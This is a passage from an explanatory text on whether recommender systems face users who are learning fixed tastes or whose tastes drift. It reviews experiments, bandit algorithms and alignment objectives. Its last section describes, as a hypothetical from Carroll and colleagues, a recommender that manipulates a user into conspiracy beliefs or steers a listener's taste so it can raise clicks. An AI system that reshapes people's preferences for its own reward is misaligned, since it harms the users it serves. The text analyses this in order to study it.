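The average error had started at about zero, so beliefs became pessimistic. In the 20-round version, 97% of buyers tried nothing new in the last round. About a third of all buyers had run out of fruits that looked worth trying but were still missing some that were better than bread. An observer who saw their stable choices might conclude that these people knew what they liked.

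The participants were less consistent than the theory predicts. They chose the bundle with the highest value, given what they knew, in only 61% of rounds, and in 65% to 69% of final rounds, when experimenting could no longer help them. Choices that contradicted earlier ones became rarer after the fifth round, but only by about 0.6 percentage points per round. Since the software revealed each value exactly, the experiment tests whether people try things, not how well they judge their own enjoyment. It gives no value for ρ below 1 that would hold for every item, because the error doesn't shrink for a fruit that a buyer never tries.

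### Preferences that moved within half an hour

The comics experiment by Liu and colleagues tested directly whether enjoyment stays fixed. Online workers each read 50 comics from a choice of five series and rated every one on a nine-point scale. Of the 360 who finished, 316 passed the attention checks. The researchers chose comics partly because most people have no strong feelings about them beforehand, so the results may overstate how easily tastes in music change.

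The main comparison was between two groups who read the same comics, ten from each of five series, in different orders. In the *cycle* order (40 people), the series alternated. In the *repeat* order (38 people), readers finished all ten comics of one series before starting the next. If preferences were fixed, each series should get the same average rating in both orders. The table shows each series' average rating in the cycle order minus its average in the repeat order.

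| Series | All readers | p-value | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.29 | 0.025 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gag | +0.13 | 0.275 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Political, conservative | +0.45 | 0.004 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Office | +0.05 | 0.694 | −0.65 | +0.55 |
| Political, liberal | +0.57 | <0.001 | −0.66 | +1.48 |

After correcting for five tests, Liu and colleagues found differences significant at the 10% level for the family series and both political series. They conclude that preferences aren't fixed even over half an hour. Daily readers preferred repetition, while the others preferred variety, perhaps because the others were still exploring or got tired of a series sooner.

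The p-values overstate the statistical evidence. The confidence intervals come from resampling single ratings, although a generous reader tends to be generous in all ten ratings. The paper describes a permutation test that would account for this by shuffling readers rather than ratings, but the p-values match the narrow intervals. If readers' averages for a series have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of each comparison is about 0.23. Of the three series, only the liberal political one would then still pass the corrected test.

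The split by reading habits has a similar weakness. Within each group of readers, all five differences have the same sign, which would also happen if the people assigned to one of the two orders happened to be more generous. Only 17 daily readers had the cycle order and 16 the repeat order. However, among the less frequent readers, the gap between the two orders widened during the session, which a constant difference in generosity can't explain.

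Even a real effect of order could come from tiredness rather than a change of taste. In the repeat order, one series always came last, when readers were tired, whereas the cycle order spread the tiredness over all five series.

Wrongly assuming that preferences are fixed also seems to have done little harm in this setting. Other participants read comics chosen by standard bandit algorithms, which make this assumption. Two of these algorithms received the highest average totals over 50 comics, about 324 points each, compared with 319 for people who chose their own series, 317 for the cycle order and 302 for the repeat order. Liu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

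### What contradictory ratings can show

Recommender researchers have long known that people contradict their own ratings. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) evaluated this noise in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. In *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, Said and Bellogín (2018) explain that it sets a lower limit, called the "magic barrier", on the error of any system that predicts ratings.

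The MovieLens figures from Chen and colleagues suggest roughly where the barrier lies. When members rated a film twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.86. If the disagreement is pure noise of the same size each time, perfect predictions of members' true tastes would correlate with single ratings at √0.86, or 0.93, and their typical error would be √(1 − 0.86), or 37% of the standard deviation of the ratings. If some of the disagreement came from tastes changing in the three years between ratings, the barrier is lower, because a system could in principle follow those changes.

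A member who gives a film four stars in 2021 and three in 2024 may have been in a better mood the first time, have seen better films since, or have changed her taste, so one pair of ratings isn't enough to tell why they differ. Comparing many pairs by the time between ratings helps distinguish noise from drift, because noise produces as much disagreement after a week as after three years, whereas drift produces more as the interval grows.

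### Telling learning from drift

Learning reduces Nora's error while her preferences stay fixed, whereas drift changes the preferences themselves. Her choices alone often look the same in both cases, but researchers can tell learning from drift by also measuring what she expects before she listens and how much she enjoys the record afterwards.

| Observation | Her taste is fixed and she is learning it | Her taste moves |
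|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment reported right after listening | Level, apart from noise | Rises or falls over time |
| Expectations before listening | Approach the reported enjoyment | Have to keep catching up with it |
| Repeated choices between records she knows well | The same, apart from noise | Change |
| A month without any jazz | No change of opinion | Boredom may wear off, or an acquired taste may fade |

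The third row is the easiest for a service to observe because it requires only a record of users' choices. A listener who has played two albums fifty times each has little left to learn about them, so if her preference between them reverses and stays reversed, her taste has probably changed. A brief reversal points to satiation or mood.

The music experiment recorded listeners' enjoyment but not their expectations. Its results suggest that errors shrink and preferences move at the same time. Listeners seem to have misjudged some styles at first, and their enjoyment also fell with repetition. They kept switching between styles to the end, even with familiar music, where they had the least to learn. If a service treated this switching as a sign that listeners did not know the styles, it would keep teaching them what they already know.

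Drift also keeps a learner's error from shrinking to zero. Suppose Nora's enjoyment of single jazz records varies around her taste with a standard deviation of 1, and her taste takes a random step of about 0.01 from one record to the next. Even if she gives each past experience the best possible weight, her typical error levels off at about 0.1 after a few hundred records. With a fixed taste, it would be about 0.03 after 1,000 records and still falling. Once the error levels off, the imperfection rate for her current taste is effectively 1, and the bounds for shrinking errors no longer guarantee that average losses vanish.

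### Following a moving taste

Some movement is regular enough to learn. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* gives the example of check-ins in New York, where people go to offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings, to gyms and churches on weekend mornings, and to bars at night. Its algorithm, HyperBandit+, divides the week into 35 periods, five for each day. A neural network receives the period and produces a matrix Θ for it, and the predicted value of an item is

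(item features)ᵀ · Θ(period) · (user features).

This lets the system apply what it learns on Friday evenings to later Friday evenings without changing its estimate of what users want on Monday mornings. It treats the drift as a fixed pattern with time as one of the inputs. The algorithm learns from clicks and skips on single items. Because half of the users in the data made fewer than nine visits in the first week, it is first trained on interactions simulated by a language model. This approach can't anticipate a change that happens only once.

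Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, study duels in which preferences may change in any round and in any way. They use *dynamic regret*, which compares the two items shown with whichever item is best at that moment. Let lead_t(a) be how far the best item's chance of beating a at round t exceeds 50%. With items a and b on show, the regret in that round is

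[lead_t(a) + lead_t(b)] / 2.

Earlier methods restarted often enough to cope with a known number of changes. But many changes don't matter, such as Nora's ninth and tenth favourite genres swapping places. Suk and Agarwal therefore count only *significant shifts*. An item becomes unsafe once the best item's leads over it, added up over some stretch of n rounds, reach √(K·n), where K is the number of items. A significant shift occurs when every item has become unsafe since the previous shift. With ten genres, a genre that wins only 27% of its duels against the best trails by 0.23 per round, so it becomes unsafe after about 190 rounds. As long as one genre remains safe, the service could keep playing it with little regret.

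It is hard to find out which genre is safe. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides Nora's mood each evening. In one mood, she narrowly prefers jazz to folk and folk to opera, but always picks jazz over opera. In the other mood, these preferences are reversed. Folk is safe because it is never far behind the best genre. But over many evenings, every pair splits 50–50, so the log contains no evidence that folk is the safe genre. Suk and Agarwal prove that for any algorithm there is a case of this kind with regret of at least T/8, even though no significant shift occurs.

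Such cases disappear if preferences satisfy two conditions at every moment. Take any three items, ranked first, second and third:

- the lead of the first over the third is at least as large as each of the other two leads (strong stochastic transitivity);
- it is no larger than the sum of those two leads (the stochastic triangle inequality).

Nora's moods break the second condition, because two of the leads are tiny and the third is enormous. If each item has a utility and choices follow the logistic curve, both conditions always hold, since the curve flattens as differences grow. Under these conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves regret of order √(K·(S + 1)·T) for S significant shifts, ignoring logarithmic factors, without being given S. It drops items that have built up too much regret and starts new copies of itself at random times and for various lengths, so that some copy soon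 detects a change.

For ten genres and 100,000 rounds, the formula gives 1,000 with no shifts and 2,000 with three. The full bound also has a factor of log T cubed, about 1,500 here, so it guarantees nothing over this many rounds. It is still useful for showing how the difficulty grows with the number of shifts.

Another limit of tracking is that the algorithm relies only on Nora's choices, which follow her perceived utilities. If she discovers jazz, it adapts to her new choices. But if she never gives jazz a chance, it keeps following her mistake, and its regret is still low by its own measure. RAES can help her learn about jazz, but it never revisits a cut, so it can't adapt when her taste changes later.

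### Which Nora should the service please?

A recommender can change its users' preferences as well as track them, and then it is less clear what it should aim for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, whose feed can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently values his first exposure to conspiracy material at −100, but once converted he values each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions, each valued as he feels it at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best under both his original and his converted preferences.

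Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over a long period pursue roughly this goal, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. Suppose the service could raise Nora's taste for pop steadily from 1 to 4 by playing her nothing else for 100 evenings. She would lose about 50 units of enjoyment over those evenings compared with listening to jazz, which she rates at 3. She would then gain 1 unit every evening and make up the loss after another 50 evenings, if we measure her enjoyment by her taste at each moment. She would lose 2 units every evening for good if we measure it by the taste she started with.

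Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find a flaw in each.

| Goal | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in her first preferences, or make her later self unhappy |
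| Natural shifts | The user as she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her to develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user now, one step at a time | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that someone declares correct | Someone has to choose the version |
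| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | Often permits only inaction |

A shorter planning horizon removes schemes that take many steps to work, like the one with pop, but it isn't a general remedy because it also leaves long-term harm out of the system's planning. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click but reduces the user's trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon can take that into account.

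Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe welcome and unwelcome influence. If Bob's story were instead about someone who comes to love a difficult kind of music, many people would approve of the outcome. We therefore can't determine from the mathematics which version of a person has authority. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles the question.

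Their model deliberately defines a version of the user broadly, to include her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. It therefore treats Nora after she has learned something and Nora after she has been worn down simply as two different versions of her. For a recommender, the distinction between learning and drift affects which plans are justified, as well as what it predicts. ParetoUD would rightly block the plan with pop, since Nora today would be better off choosing her own music. But it would also stop the service from playing her jazz, because she currently values jazz at 1.5 and would rather have folk. To justify the jazz, the service has to treat her low opinion of it as a mistake about a taste she already has, rather than as a preference it should respect.
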